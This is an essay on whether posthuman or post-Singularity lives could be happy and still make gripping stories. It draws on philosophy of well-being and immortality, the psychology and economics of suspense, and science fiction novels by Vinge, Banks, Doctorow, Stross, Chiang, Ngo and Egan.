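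Cameron's case counts against the idea that people need pain to feel well. She reports almost no negative emotions, and her report is easy to understand. Her life also contradicts the simplest version of the fear about the speck of dust. If every brain rescaled its feelings to fit its past experience, she should have found surgery unbearable after many years with hardly any pain. Yudkowsky likewise says he has never heard of people without pain finding a shortage of pleasure intolerable.

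But Cameron's mutations constantly weaken the process that produces pain, so her case is little evidence of how someone with an ordinary brain would feel if they had simply been protected from injury. That person's sense of pain would be intact, and they might well find a speck of dust horrible. Engineers who wanted to abolish suffering would therefore probably have to change brains as well as make the world safer. Cameron is also only one person, and most of what we know about her feelings comes from her own reports.

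### A letter from someone happier than we can imagine

Cameron's happiness is ordinary happiness with less to interrupt it. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2010) imagines a happiness much further from human experience. The letter's writer, a posthuman whom the reader could become, asks her to remember the best moment of her life. If that moment is eight kilometres above her ordinary state, the posthuman tells her, then the posthuman lives a million light years up. The posthuman could call this feeling "surpassing bliss", but warns that people invented such words to describe human experience.

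We can't imagine the feeling described in Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", just as Nagel argued that we can't imagine what it is like to be a bat. But the feeling isn't obviously untranslatable, because the letter tells us that it is good, that it resembles our best moments more than our ordinary ones, and that we should want it. The letter also says that there is no "wall of blinding light" along the way and that the change could be as gradual as growing up, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's opaque wall. However, the letter is fiction that Bostrom had to make readable to humans, and a real posthuman might find much less to say to us.

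Whether such a life would be happy, in the sense of going well for the person living it, depends on what well-being is. Hedonists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, hold that only pleasure is good and only pain or displeasure is bad. On this view the posthuman is very well off if its state is extremely pleasant, and we can understand that without being able to imagine the state. But it would be hard to know whether the state was pleasant. Some hedonists think all pleasures share a certain feeling, and we could not check whether the posthuman's state had it. Others think an experience is a pleasure if the person having it likes it for its own sake. That would be easier to find out, because we could ask the posthuman or see whether it tried to prolong the experience.

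Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not it brings her pleasure. If they are right, well-being is fairly easy to recognise even in a very alien mind. Anyone who knew that a mind wanted park benches would know that more benches were good for it, if anything was. But the theory also seems to imply that some lives most people would pity are going very well. Engineers could make a mind that wanted only to count its own fingers, and if it got to do so, the theory implies that hardly any life could go better.

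Objective-list theorists hold that some things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. They can therefore say what is wrong with both the finger-counter and the agent that is happy on its empty square. A hedonist would have to call that agent well off if its subjective reward really were pleasure. If the posthuman has wiser thoughts and deeper friendships than we do, a list theorist can recognise its life as good without knowing how it feels.

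A list might also be incomplete, however, and this is the science fiction writers' best argument. The letter asks the reader to imagine a world in which all the music had dried up, and then to consider what else she might be missing because she lacks the right sense for it. If such goods exist, a posthuman's life could be going well in ways that don't appear on any human list. A list theorist can't easily rule them out, whereas a hedonist would say that they matter only for the pleasure they bring, and a desire theorist would say that they matter only if somebody wants them.

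To compare human and posthuman life, we might have to rely on the testimony of people who had lived both. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing human pleasures in the same way, by asking those who have experienced both which is better. Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't "lived it both ways", but a posthuman who had once been human would have. However, the redesign would have changed her too. If engineers had made her love her new life, she would praise it sincerely whether or not it was better, so her testimony might be unreliable.

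## What makes a story tense, and would posthuman lives supply it?

Posthumans might be happy in a way that readers could understand, and still be too dull to read about. Yudkowsky once assumed this. In *Serious Stories*, his essay on Read the Sequences, he recalls the advice in writing manuals that stories must have conflict. The novelist Orson Scott Card wrote that stories are about people's pain, and Jack Bickham, who taught fiction writing, wrote that every scene must end in disaster. Yudkowsky was then picturing AI as a genie that granted wishes safely, so anyone could wish their problems away. He concluded that a Singularity that went well would be "the end of all stories".

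The conclusion left him with a nagging doubt. Later, when he had decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, he wondered whether the lack of stories had been a warning. He tried out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A world where nothing goes wrong, or where nobody feels pain or sorrow, contains no stories worth reading.
2. If you wouldn't want to read about a world, you wouldn't want to live in it.
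3. So even a very good life needs a little pain.

He gives reasons to doubt both premises. Against the second, he says that what makes a good story differs from what makes a good life. The *Iliad* and *Romeo and Juliet* are among the best stories, but hardly anyone would choose to live through them. He also asks whether most of his readers' lives seem emptier because no assassin has shot at them in a long time.

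He counters the first by suggesting that great stories may be tragic only because of how human readers work. Printed words have a weak effect on a brain, so authors have to exaggerate. It is much easier to make a person feel intense pain than equally intense pleasure, so perhaps happiness just "can't shout loud enough". If so, readers with different brains might enjoy a story in which everyone is delighted.

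Yudkowsky also suggests that a story may need its hero to strive but not to suffer. He finds it grating when a hero defeats the villain with a snap of the fingers, but the problem may be that the hero made no effort. He says this could perhaps be tested.

### The sniper and the gas cloud

The psychologists Brewer and Lichtenstein had already run experiments relevant to this question. Their paper *Stories Are to Entertain* (1982) separates the events of a story from the order in which an author presents them. It uses the example of a man called Charles and a sniper outside his house to show that the same events can have three different effects.

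To create *suspense*, the author mentions the sniper first, and then has Charles get up from his chair and walk slowly to the window. To create *surprise*, she leaves the sniper out. Charles walks to the window, it breaks, and he falls dead. To create *curiosity*, she begins with Charles dead and the police finding broken glass, so readers know something has happened and want to find out what.

None of these requires pain. Brewer and Lichtenstein say suspense needs an early event that could have significant consequences, good or bad, for a character. A story about a man waiting to hear whether he has won a scholarship would qualify. The character need not be worried, either. Charles doesn't know he is in danger, so only the reader is in suspense.

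Brewer and Lichtenstein gave people short narratives, stopped them at fixed points, and asked how much suspense, surprise or curiosity they felt. The ratings rose and fell as the theory predicted. People preferred narratives that produced one of these feelings to those that produced none, and liked them more if the feeling was resolved. When asked whether each text was a story, most said that an account of somebody simply pursuing a goal, such as a man driving home from the office, was not.

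The University of Alberta's page on the earlier experiments, *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)*, describes a text in which a similar journey is much more tense. Sam Levine, a tired district attorney, gets into his old Volkswagen for the 20-minute drive home. Across the street, a man in a Cadillac starts a 10-minute timer on a bomb hidden in Levine's car. Levine isn't doing anything more strenuous than before, but few readers would stop reading at that point.

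In another experiment, Brewer and Lichtenstein removed goals. In one text, a tank of nerve gas explodes and a cloud rolls down a hill towards a sleeping village. Nobody in it strives for anything, yet most readers of such texts still called them stories. So a story doesn't need striving, and pursuing an easy goal isn't enough to make a text a story. Yudkowsky never said that striving was the only way to make a story work, and he presumably had harder goals in mind than getting home, so these results don't refute him. The examples Brewer and Lichtenstein report are also mostly about death, so we can learn little from them about whether a hoped-for pleasure can hold a reader as well as a mortal threat.

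Their theory covers stories meant mainly to entertain. When they tested published fiction, nearly all the pieces from popular magazines produced the expected pattern of feelings, and almost none of the avant-garde pieces did. Readers mostly didn't consider the avant-garde pieces stories, though some people presumably enjoy them. A book about posthumans might therefore be worth reading even without tension, as a good travel book can be.

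### Measuring suspense

The economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica turned suspense into a quantity. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, imagine a reader who gives each possible outcome a probability and revises it as she reads. A moment is suspenseful if her beliefs may be about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just done so. Before each scene they calculate

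E Σ (m′ − m)²

where m is the probability she gives an outcome now, and m′ is the probability she will give it after the scene. The sum runs over all the outcomes, and E means the average over everything the scene might reveal.

Suppose a story has two possible outcomes, escape and capture, and the next scene will settle which happens. The reader gives escape a probability p. With probability p she will learn that the prisoner escapes, and her belief in escape will rise by 1 − p. Otherwise it will fall by p. The average squared change in that belief is

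p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Her belief in capture changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the sum for both outcomes is 2p(1 − p). At even odds this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If she is 99 per cent sure of escape, it is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. In their basic version of the model, Ely and colleagues take the square root of the sum, which gives about 0.71 and 0.14. The near-certain escape is then about a fifth as suspenseful as the even one. Without the square root, it would be about a twenty-fifth as suspenseful.

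An author can't increase the raw sum by adding clever clues, and can only decide how to spread it over the book. If the outcome is clear by the end and readers know what to expect from the author, the average total over the whole book depends only on the odds at the start. Ely and colleagues call this total a "budget of variance". In Dubner's *How to Create Suspense*, a radio programme about the research, Ely describes the power to change someone's beliefs as a scarce resource.

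Because of the square root, a story creates the most suspense by resolving its uncertainty evenly across chapters. A murder mystery that starts at even odds has 0.5 of uncertainty to resolve. If one chapter reveals everything, the total suspense is √0.5, or about 0.71. If four chapters each resolve 0.125, the total is 4 × √0.125, or about 1.41, twice as much. The table shows an example where the first chapter makes the reader suspect the heroine. In each later chapter, either the evidence against her gets a little stronger or a twist makes her look innocent.

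| Chapter | Belief that she is guilty, without a twist | Chance of a twist | Belief that she is guilty, after a twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 93% | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% | 0% |

The twists become rarer and larger as the book goes on, which will be familiar to anyone who reads thrillers.

There is some evidence that people respond to what the formula measures. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports results supporting the model from a game based on blackjack, which varied how much suspense players should feel from moment to moment. Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, analysed television audiences for English Premier League football over nearly 50,000 minutes of play. Suspense, surprise and what they call shock (how far the likely result had moved from what people expected before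 kick-off) all helped to explain how many people were watching. Games suit the model unusually well, though, because they have clear outcomes and odds that a researcher can estimate, whereas it is harder to say what a reader of *Middlemarch* is uncertain about.

### Foresight and equal rivals

A being that could foresee everything that would happen would never feel suspense. If posthumans predict much better than we do, many of our cliffhangers would bore them, just as an adult rarely feels suspense during noughts and crosses. But a more capable mind can also attempt harder problems. Someone who could factor a hundred-digit number at a glance might be unsure for years whether she would ever factor a much longer one.

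Opponents matter even more. By the Elo formula, a chess player with an 800-point advantage has an expected score of about 0.99, so if we ignore draws, the suspense in the result is about 0.02. If the players are equal, the suspense is 0.5, whether they are beginners or far better than any human. Posthumans who had to deal with other posthumans could therefore have plenty to be tense about. The writers' worry would apply best to a world with one dominant mind, or one in which everybody agreed about everything.

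Human readers may also find a story less tense because they foresee the ending, even if they can't foresee anything else. The blog post *The suspense budget* applies the model to fiction about superintelligence. As in the chess argument, a reader can't guess the machine's next move, but a reader who knows the genre is nearly certain that the machine will win, so little suspense is left in the outcome. The post describes finding a novel about aligning a superintelligence a little flat for this reason, and suggests that people who knew the genre less well might not find it so.

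The post also describes several ways out. One is to make the audience wonder about something other than the ending they already know. The Chorus opens *Romeo and Juliet* by announcing that the lovers will die, and the audience wonders how and why. A story might likewise assume that a superintelligence will take control of the solar system, and make readers wonder whether two sisters will forgive each other before it does. An author can also defy the expectations of the genre, though only until readers come to expect that too, or reveal an outcome that nobody had considered.

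Uncertainty isn't enough by itself, because nobody is gripped by a coin toss with nothing riding on it. Ely and colleagues accept this. They say there is little scope for suspense when people don't care about the outcome, and that if people care too much, for example while waiting for news of an operation, they will be in no mood for entertainment. One version of their formula multiplies each squared change by a weight a, which measures how much the outcome matters to the reader:

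E Σ a(m′ − m)²

If every a is zero, the suspense is zero whatever the odds.

This gives the science fiction writers a better argument than the one about predictable endings. If posthuman values were untranslatable, readers could not tell a good outcome from a bad one, and might not care which happened. A chapter could end with a 50 per cent chance that the "vrill" would fail and create no tension.

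But readers can care about an outcome without understanding why it matters. Alfred Hitchcock used the word "MacGuffin" for the thing that everyone in a thriller is after, and thought the audience hardly needed to know what it was. In *North by Northwest* it is some government secrets on microfilm. Viewers need to know only that dangerous people want it and that Cary Grant is in the way. Similarly, an author could make readers care about the vrill by showing someone they liked becoming desperate to save it. Readers would have to recognise the desperation, so the author would need at least a few posthumans whose reactions made sense to us.

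A reader needs even less to be curious. If a story described a posthuman city abandoned overnight, she would want to know what had happened, even if she had no idea whether its people were better off.

### Suspense when we know the ending

People seem to feel suspense at films they have already seen several times. If suspense comes only from possible changes in belief, they should feel none, because they give the ending a probability of 1 and the formula then gives a suspense of 0. Philosophers call this the paradox of suspense. Three claims each seem true but can't all be: suspense requires uncertainty, people who know an ending are not uncertain about it, and they feel suspense anyway.

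The psychologist Richard Gerrig found evidence for one explanation in *Suspense in the Absence of Uncertainty* (1989). He had people read passages that cast doubt on well-known facts, such as one suggesting that George Washington might refuse to become the first American president. Readers then took longer to confirm that he did become president. They still knew this, but it came to mind less readily while they were absorbed in the passage. Gerrig thought that people treat events in stories as new because they are used to doing so in life, where events don't repeat exactly.

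The philosopher Noël Carroll held that a viewer need only imagine that the outcome is uncertain to feel suspense, just as she can shudder at the thought of falling while standing safely behind a railing. Robert Yanal doubted that people who properly remember the ending feel suspense at all. He thought they feel something else, such as anticipation, and mistake it for suspense. Aaron Smuts argued that suspense doesn't require uncertainty. In his view, we feel it when we badly want to affect what happens and can't, and someone who has seen the film before is just as unable to warn a character in danger.

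These explanations have different consequences for posthumans. If Gerrig is right, people feel suspense when they watch a film again because they don't recall everything relevant, and a mind that always did would not feel it. If Carroll is right, a posthuman with perfect foresight could still enjoy a thriller, provided she could imagine not knowing the ending. On Smuts's view, she would feel suspense whenever she foresaw a disaster she couldn't prevent, and the better her foresight, the earlier the feeling would start. A posthuman who could edit her memory could more simply delete the ending and watch the film again.

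The evidence about spoilers is also mixed. Ely and colleagues say that revealing everything at once gives the least suspense possible, which they think matches most people's experience. They cite two psychologists, Nicholas Christenfeld and Jonathan Leavitt, who found that readers liked stories more after a spoiler. But that result appeared only when the researchers announced the spoiler, not when they put it into the text. Ely and colleagues suspect that the readers guessed what answer the researchers wanted. Even if they didn't, people may enjoy a story for its style or characters, so the result wouldn't show that they felt more suspense.

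### Three hundred years at forty-two

Even if posthuman lives contained hard problems, equal rivals and outcomes that mattered, there might be only so many of them that one person could care about. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that anybody who lived long enough would run out of things to care about. The title refers to a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, in which an elixir has kept the heroine at the age of 42 for three centuries. She has become bored, indifferent and cold, and in the end she refuses to take any more of the elixir and dies.

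Williams begins by asking what reason we have to go on living. Some desires are conditional on being alive. A woman who expects to be alive next week will want food then, but this gives her no reason to stay alive. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a symphony or see her daughter grow up, do give her a reason to stay alive. Williams calls these categorical desires, and thinks death is bad for us largely because it prevents us from satisfying them.

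Williams then sets two conditions that an endless life must meet for someone to reasonably want it. The person living it must be her, and the life must be suitably related to the aims that make her want to survive. If her character stays much the same, he thinks everything that could mean anything to someone with that character will eventually have happened to her, and she will be as bored as EM. If her character keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but the person she becomes will care about different things, so it is unclear why she should look forward to that life now.

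Vinge describes a similar dilemma in his 1993 talk, when discussing the best future we could hope for. He says a mind of fixed capacity can't live for ever, because within a few thousand years it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. To keep living, it would have to grow. But he asks what fellow-feeling it could have with its original self when it had become great enough and looked back. He adds that the later mind would be everything the original was, and vastly more.

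When Vinge says that a mind of fixed capacity would repeat itself, he presumably means that its thoughts would become more and more alike. He can't be relying on the proof that a finite computer must literally repeat itself, because the repetition could take far too long. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it always does the same thing in the same state, and nothing reaches it from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps and then cycle forever. But even 300 bits, enough to hold about half a line of this text, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A mind the size of ours would not return to an earlier state within a few thousand years, and one that received news from outside might never do so.

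A looping mind wouldn't necessarily be bored, either. If its memory was full, it would have to forget something to learn anything new, and a person who has forgotten an opera can hear it again as if for the first time. Someone who watched her for ten thousand years might find her tedious even while she enjoyed herself. So a story about Vinge's mind could be dull even if the mind enjoyed its life, whereas EM has come to find life dull.

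### Fischer's reply to Williams

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He agrees that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A man who is afraid of heights might climb a mountain to prove to himself that he can, and then have no reason to do it again. But Fischer argues that other pleasures are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex and beautiful scenery. Anyone would get sick of eating the same meal three times a day, but she could enjoy it indefinitely if she had it every few months.

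Williams asked for something that would make boredom unthinkable for an immortal. Burley (2009) reports Fischer's answer that this is too much to ask. People don't require this of an ordinary eighty-year life before calling it worthwhile, so why require it of an endless one? An immortal who was bored one afternoon in five might still be very glad to be alive.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) later argued in *Immortality and Boredom* against what they call the Necessary Boredom Thesis, the claim that immortality would have to be boring. They point out that there are several kinds of immortality and several kinds of boredom, and say that the thesis fails for various combinations of the two. They also distinguish self-focused desires from other-focused ones. Wanting to eat a warm chocolate chip cookie is self-focused, while wanting your child to enjoy one is other-focused. A grandmother who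 had lost her own taste for cookies in her third century could still want her grandchildren to enjoy them, and there might always be more grandchildren.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works. It is hard to imagine her learning everything or tiring of trying. The example is convincing for a human scientist but less so for a posthuman one, since a much better mind might finish physics. She could then turn to mathematics, which has no last theorem, though she might not find every theorem interesting.

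These replies all deal with Williams's first danger, boredom. 1000-Word Philosophy addresses the second, that the immortal would turn into somebody else, by comparing us to toddlers. A toddler has good reason to live to adulthood, even though the adult will want things the toddler never considered. The same could be true of us and our distant future selves. On his podcast *Mortality Matters*, Matthew Jernberg likewise rejects the idea that an immortal life is worth wanting only if we could recognise it as human. He thinks this condition just requires the future to resemble the present, and he objects to it as a form of conservatism.

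Both points seem right about what is worth wanting, but neither shows that novelists could make posthuman lives interesting to human readers. A toddler who will be glad to have grown up might still be bored by a film about a divorce, though she would probably notice that the people in it were upset.

Fischer doesn't show, or need to show, that every immortal would avoid boredom. Boredom may depend a good deal on the person, since some people are bored at forty and others are still busy at ninety-five. Engineers could also try to remove boredom altogether. Yudkowsky is wary of that because he thinks boredom is about as indispensable as sympathy, but he points out that people whose old pleasures never faded might still want to look for new ones.

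### Odysseus turns down immortality

Martha Nussbaum gave a different reason for thinking that an immortal life would lack what we value in stories. In *Transcending Humanity*, the last essay in her book *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she discusses the goddess Calypso, who offers to make Odysseus ageless and immortal if he will stay on her island. He admits his wife Penelope is less beautiful and will grow old, but he still wants to go home, even though he expects to suffer on the way.

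Nussbaum thinks that readers want Odysseus to refuse Calypso's offer of immortality, and that refusing it isn't a mistake. The qualities they admire in him, such as courage and endurance, make sense only in a life with human limits. A god who can't be killed or badly hurt has little opportunity to be brave, and even winning a race would be a different sort of achievement for a runner who never got tired. She still thinks people can try to become much more perceptive and generous than most manage to be, but she sees this as getting better at human life rather than escaping it, as Calypso's offer would have allowed.

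The argument is persuasive about Greek gods, but Ferrero's objection to Scheffler applies here too, since an Odysseus who never aged could still be in pain, get lost and miss his wife. Nussbaum later gave up the claim that our values depend on mortality, and in *The Damage of Death* (2013) she regarded it as one of the false consolations that philosophers offer about dying.

The *Odyssey* also contains some evidence against her earlier view. When Hermes brings Zeus's order to let Odysseus go, Calypso is furious. She complains that the gods resent any goddess who takes a mortal lover, and points out that she saved Odysseus from the sea. Then she obeys and helps him build a boat. She can't die, but she can lose somebody, and people have understood her easily for more than two and a half thousand years. That may be because Homer, who wrote her, was human.

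### Does a good life need to be a good story?

Yudkowsky's second premise linked the worlds we want to read about to the worlds we want to live in. The philosopher David Velleman defends a more careful link between stories and lives in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He argues that we can't work out how good a life is by adding up how well it goes at each moment, because the order of those moments matters too.

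Suppose we score each quarter of a life for how well it goes. One person scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another scores 8, 6, 4 and 2. The totals are equal, but most people would prefer the first life. Velleman thinks more than a liking for improvement explains this. In one of his examples, two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage, followed by equal amounts of contentment. One divorces, happily remarries, and regards the ten years as wasted. The other learns from the troubles and saves the marriage, which is stronger because of them. Velleman thinks the one who saved the marriage has the better life, because what happened later changed what the bad years meant, as the end of a novel can change what we make of its beginning.

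If Velleman is right, a posthuman who had never had a bad year would miss this good. She would not necessarily be worse off, since few people would choose ten years of misery for the satisfaction of having learned from them. A setback can also become worthwhile later without having been miserable. A posthuman who spent a pleasant century on a theory that turned out to be wrong might be very pleased to find a use for it. An endless life would have no ending to settle what the rest had meant, but it could contain episodes that ended, as a long-running series does.

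Velleman doesn't apply this to every creature. He thinks a cow can be well or badly off at a given moment but can't care how its life goes as a whole, so the order of its good and bad days makes no difference to it. Some posthumans might be more like the cow in this respect, however clever they were. The merging and dividing minds that Vinge describes might not last long enough as single individuals to have a life with a shape.

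The British philosopher Galen Strawson says that some people are already rather like this and are no worse off for it. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects two claims that often go together: that people naturally experience their lives as stories, and that they ought to, because a good life requires it. He calls himself "Episodic", meaning that he doesn't think of his present self as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. He knows that he is the same human being who was once a child, but he has little interest in his life as a narrative. He thinks that Episodic people can love, keep friends and behave well, and that constantly turning one's life into a story may get in the way of understanding it.

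Velleman and Strawson disagree less than it may seem. Velleman mainly claims that the order of events can make a life better, which could be true even for someone who never thought about that order. But if Strawson is right that a life can be excellent without feeling like a story to the person living it, the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument looks doubtful. A future could then be a very good place to live even if its inhabitants had no use for stories about themselves. Other people could still tell those stories. A biographer could write a tense book about an Episodic explorer crossing a glacier, because the tension depends on the reader wondering whether the ice will hold.

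## How have writers told stories set after a Singularity?

Science fiction writers have published dozens of stories set after a Singularity, although Campbell said nobody could write one. In *Visions of the Metanovel*, the American novelist Rucker (2022) recalls that Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) convinced him it was possible. He is impatient with the "timid souls" who think writers cannot write about what comes after the Singularity.

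The online Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists several ways round the problem. An author can show how the Singularity affects animals or people who miss out on it, jump over the event, stop just before it, or choose an untypical hero today's readers can sympathise with. Most of these methods keep readers out of the posthuman mind, so stories that use them can't show whether such a mind is ever afraid.

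In *Terrible Angels*, an essay on the Singularity in fiction, Broderick (2012) argues that stories set after a Singularity would be hard to write even without minds greater than ours. If technology advances in ever steeper waves, each starting as the last one flattens, writers can't use past trends to work out what comes next. Broderick counts G. Harry Stine among the forerunners of this idea. Stine complained in 1961 that science fiction was too conservative. Many of his own forecasts had failed badly by 1996, but when Broderick asked him again that year, he replied that it was still too conservative.

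This kind of opacity is unpredictability, which need not stop a novelist, because she only has to invent something readers can follow, not guess right. Australian Book Review asks how readers could understand or care about the vastly advanced beings in a novel by Broderick and another by Egan. It finds that Broderick mainly handles this by keeping to human characters' points of view as far as he can.

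### The people left behind

In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people travel into the far future inside stasis fields, bubbles in which no time passes. When they come out, Earth's cities are in ruins and nobody is there. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), two characters suspect that humanity became superintelligent and left, and Vinge seems to favour this explanation but never confirms it.

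The plot is a murder mystery. Someone has tampered with the equipment so that one woman stays behind when everyone else jumps ahead in time, and she grows old alone on the planet. Only a few hundred people remain, so every death makes extinction more likely. These are ordinary dangers, and Vinge avoids the question of what danger meant to those who left.

He does give one glimpse of them. Shortly before the disappearance, a group of slightly superhuman people was distilling antimatter from the sun. Two years later, a slightly more intelligent group found such projects "boring", in the essay's word. Any schoolchild would understand that word, but we can't tell from it what the second group found interesting instead.

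The American writer Ted Chiang (2000) leaves out even the danger. His story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", first published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make all the discoveries and share them by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't receive. Human scientists try to interpret the results by deciphering old metahuman papers, taking appliances apart, and studying a collider under the Gobi Desert with a neutrino detector that they don't understand either.

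The editor notes that the economy is abundant and that humans face no danger of assimilation or extinction. But people have lost the chance to discover anything first, and his determined cheerfulness makes this rather sad. Some have also lost their children. A metahuman's parents must either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child away from it, which the editor compares to the deprivation of Kaspar Hauser, a German youth who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. Almost no parents now choose the gene therapy that produces metahuman children.

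That comparison assumes that humans who can't follow a metahuman conversation can still tell what would be bad for a metahuman. Chiang doesn't say whether the grown metahumans are happy.

### Great minds at a distance

Crooked Timber's *Draft Hugos preview* (2005) observes that if the new minds are unimaginable, a novelist has to suppose that they still coexist with humans in some way. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge arranges this by making location in the galaxy limit how intelligent anything can be. Near the centre even human thought fails, Earth lies in a slow region further out, and the godlike Powers can exist only at the outer edge.

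Humans at that edge wake an ancient Power called the Blight, which enslaves whole civilisations. One family escapes to a medieval planet with something that might stop it, and the rest of the book is mostly a chase and a rescue. A reader doesn't need to know what the Blight wants. The website *SF Reviews* sums up what follows its release as "Badness ensues", and even that thin idea of the danger is nearly enough for suspense.

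The planet's inhabitants, the Tines, are doglike creatures who are intelligent only in packs. Several animals think together by sound and make up one person. If one of them dies, the rest are still a person, but perhaps not quite the same one. A pack that goes into battle therefore risks a loss for which humans have no exact equivalent. Vinge has altered the concept of danger here, but readers understand it within a few chapters. However, the Tines are only about as clever as we are, and Vinge is much vaguer about what the Powers have to fear.

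The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks put superhuman minds in charge of the Culture, a civilisation with no poverty and hardly any disease, and set most of his plots at its borders. In *The Player of Games* (1988), Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best players, is bored because so little depends on whether he wins. He finds the danger his home lacks when he travels to a cruel empire, where a vast, complicated game decides who will be emperor and losing can cost a player his life.

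Banks sometimes looks more closely at the Minds, the machines that run the Culture. In *Excession* (1996), they spend their spare time exploring imaginary universes with different laws of physics, which they call Infinite Fun Space. Banks says this is fun but describes almost nothing else about it. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a Mind is still grieving, centuries later, for people it killed in a war. Its grief is moving but entirely human, so Banks may have imagined a human veteran with more processing power rather than a greater mind.

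### When murder is an inconvenience

Doctorow published *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, his novel about backups, two years before he reported other writers' worry about danger. Its narrator, Julius, says in the first line that he has lived long enough "to see the cure for death". According to Publishers Weekly, he is over a hundred, which is relatively young in his world, and respect is the only wealth left. An implant lets everyone see how respected everyone else is. Julius wants to join the volunteers who run Disney World and perfect the Haunted Mansion ride.

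Somebody has him murdered, and while his friends wait for his replacement body, a rival group takes over another of the park's attractions. He loses some time and a tactical advantage. The blog review *Funny, frightening look at a future dominated by immortal adolescence* (2007) says that death has lost its sting in this society, and that life seems to have lost its meaning too. In an online discussion, The WELL's *Cory Doctorow* (2003), a reader told the author that he kept getting stuck on how casually the characters killed themselves when they were ill. Both readers easily understood what had changed, but they disliked it.

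Status, friendship and the fate of a favourite ride replace death as the stakes. People have ruined their health over less, even if these stakes can sound trivial. Later in the book Julius's implant fails, so he can no longer make backups. He refuses to repair it because he would have to restart from an old copy and lose everything he has lived through since. This puts him in danger again, in the same altered sense as the upload who fell in love after her last backup.

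Happiness is less secure. In a passage reproduced on Creative Commons' *Cory Doctorow*, Julius raves about the frontiers open to everybody, and his friend Dan answers that some people are "deadheading", or sleeping through decades or centuries in the hope of something better. Dan thinks these people have run dry. The novel is good evidence that a story can work without death or scarcity, but hardly any evidence about greater minds, because none of its characters is much cleverer than the reader.

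### Through the change

*Accelerando* follows three generations of a family from the near future until long after most of the solar system has become computers. In a scene described in Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?*, the uploaded crew of a starship are passing time in a copy of a 300-year-old Amsterdam pub, with a 16-page beer menu, when a journalist asks whether they believe in the Singularity. In a review also titled *Accelerando*, Cruickshank (2019) notes that the novel's tone is deliberately prosaic and that new technology stops seeming strange soon after people start using it. This is much like the receding horizon that Vinge accepted in 1998.

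The danger comes from minds outside the family. HiLobrow's plot summary, *Hadron Age SF (42)*, says the question at the end is whether the characters can leave the solar system in time, since microscopic AIs tend to turn all the spare matter around a star into more of themselves. Some of the new minds want to break up the Earth for a few per cent more computing power. Rucker was outraged on the Earth's behalf, and saw no real difference between this and people filling in a wetland to build a shopping mall. His reaction came easily because the threat in Stross's story is that people will be forced out of their home.

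In *Accelerando*, Stross invents an economy that might be untranslatable. The new minds trade through "Economics 2.0", a system so complicated that nobody can take part without giving up much of what makes a mind human. We never see it from the inside. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the main characters watch the great events from outside and keep their essential humanity, however often they copy themselves or come back to life. The novel is therefore partly another story about those left behind, even though it seems to be about becoming posthuman.

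*The Gentle Romance* (2025), by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, begins with a lonely programmer who reluctantly turns on the AI assistant in his glasses. The assistant tells him that one day he will be posthuman and will look back and love his present self, but he doesn't believe it. Over the years he acquires an AI model of his own thinking, then a brain scanner, then an implant that lets him remember what his copies have done. He and his wife, Elena, give up their bodies and later merge into a single person, whom Ngo calls "ze". Ze raises three children, joins a hivemind, and has to decide whether to leave for the stars.

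The danger in the story is mostly that of rejection. After his first date with Elena, the man notices "a sense of danger" and traces it to a girl who once called him a creep and a woman who never turned up at a restaurant. Elena is afraid that he will leave her. These fears provide nearly all the tension, and they fade as the couple grow closer. Ngo spends several paragraphs on the first date and the doubts that follow it, but covers whole lifetimes of posthuman wonders in one sentence. The children play in worlds too alien for their parent to take in, and Ngo doesn't describe those worlds from the children's point of view.

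At the end, the hivemind splits up so that each member can choose whether to go. The man is alone in his head for the first time in decades and can't understand how he ever bore the loneliness. He remembers who he used to be and finds that he does love that earlier self. Ngo makes love, loneliness and fear larger but doesn't otherwise change them. Readers who commented on the story recognised all these feelings but disagreed about what had happened. Some found it inspiring, while others thought the couple had died in hospital when they gave up their bodies, and that something else had continued in their place. Readers may understand every emotion in a character's life and still be unable to tell whether it went well.

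### Characters who were never human

Yatima, the hero of Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), has no human past. A computer grows Yatima from a digital seed, without parents, in a city of minds that run as software. According to *The New Atlantis*, Egan explores uploading and generating minds in far more detail than Doctorow does in his novel *Walkaway*.

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, two neutron stars collide, and the radiation devastates life on Earth. Yatima, a software mind, and a friend try to warn the people who still have bodies, but many don't believe them. The software minds survive in their shielded machines, but they are badly shaken. They had used their physics to predict that the collision was millions of years away, and they can't be sure what else it gets wrong. Much of the later tension comes from a scientific problem, and readers can share that tension because Egan explains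 the physics at some length.

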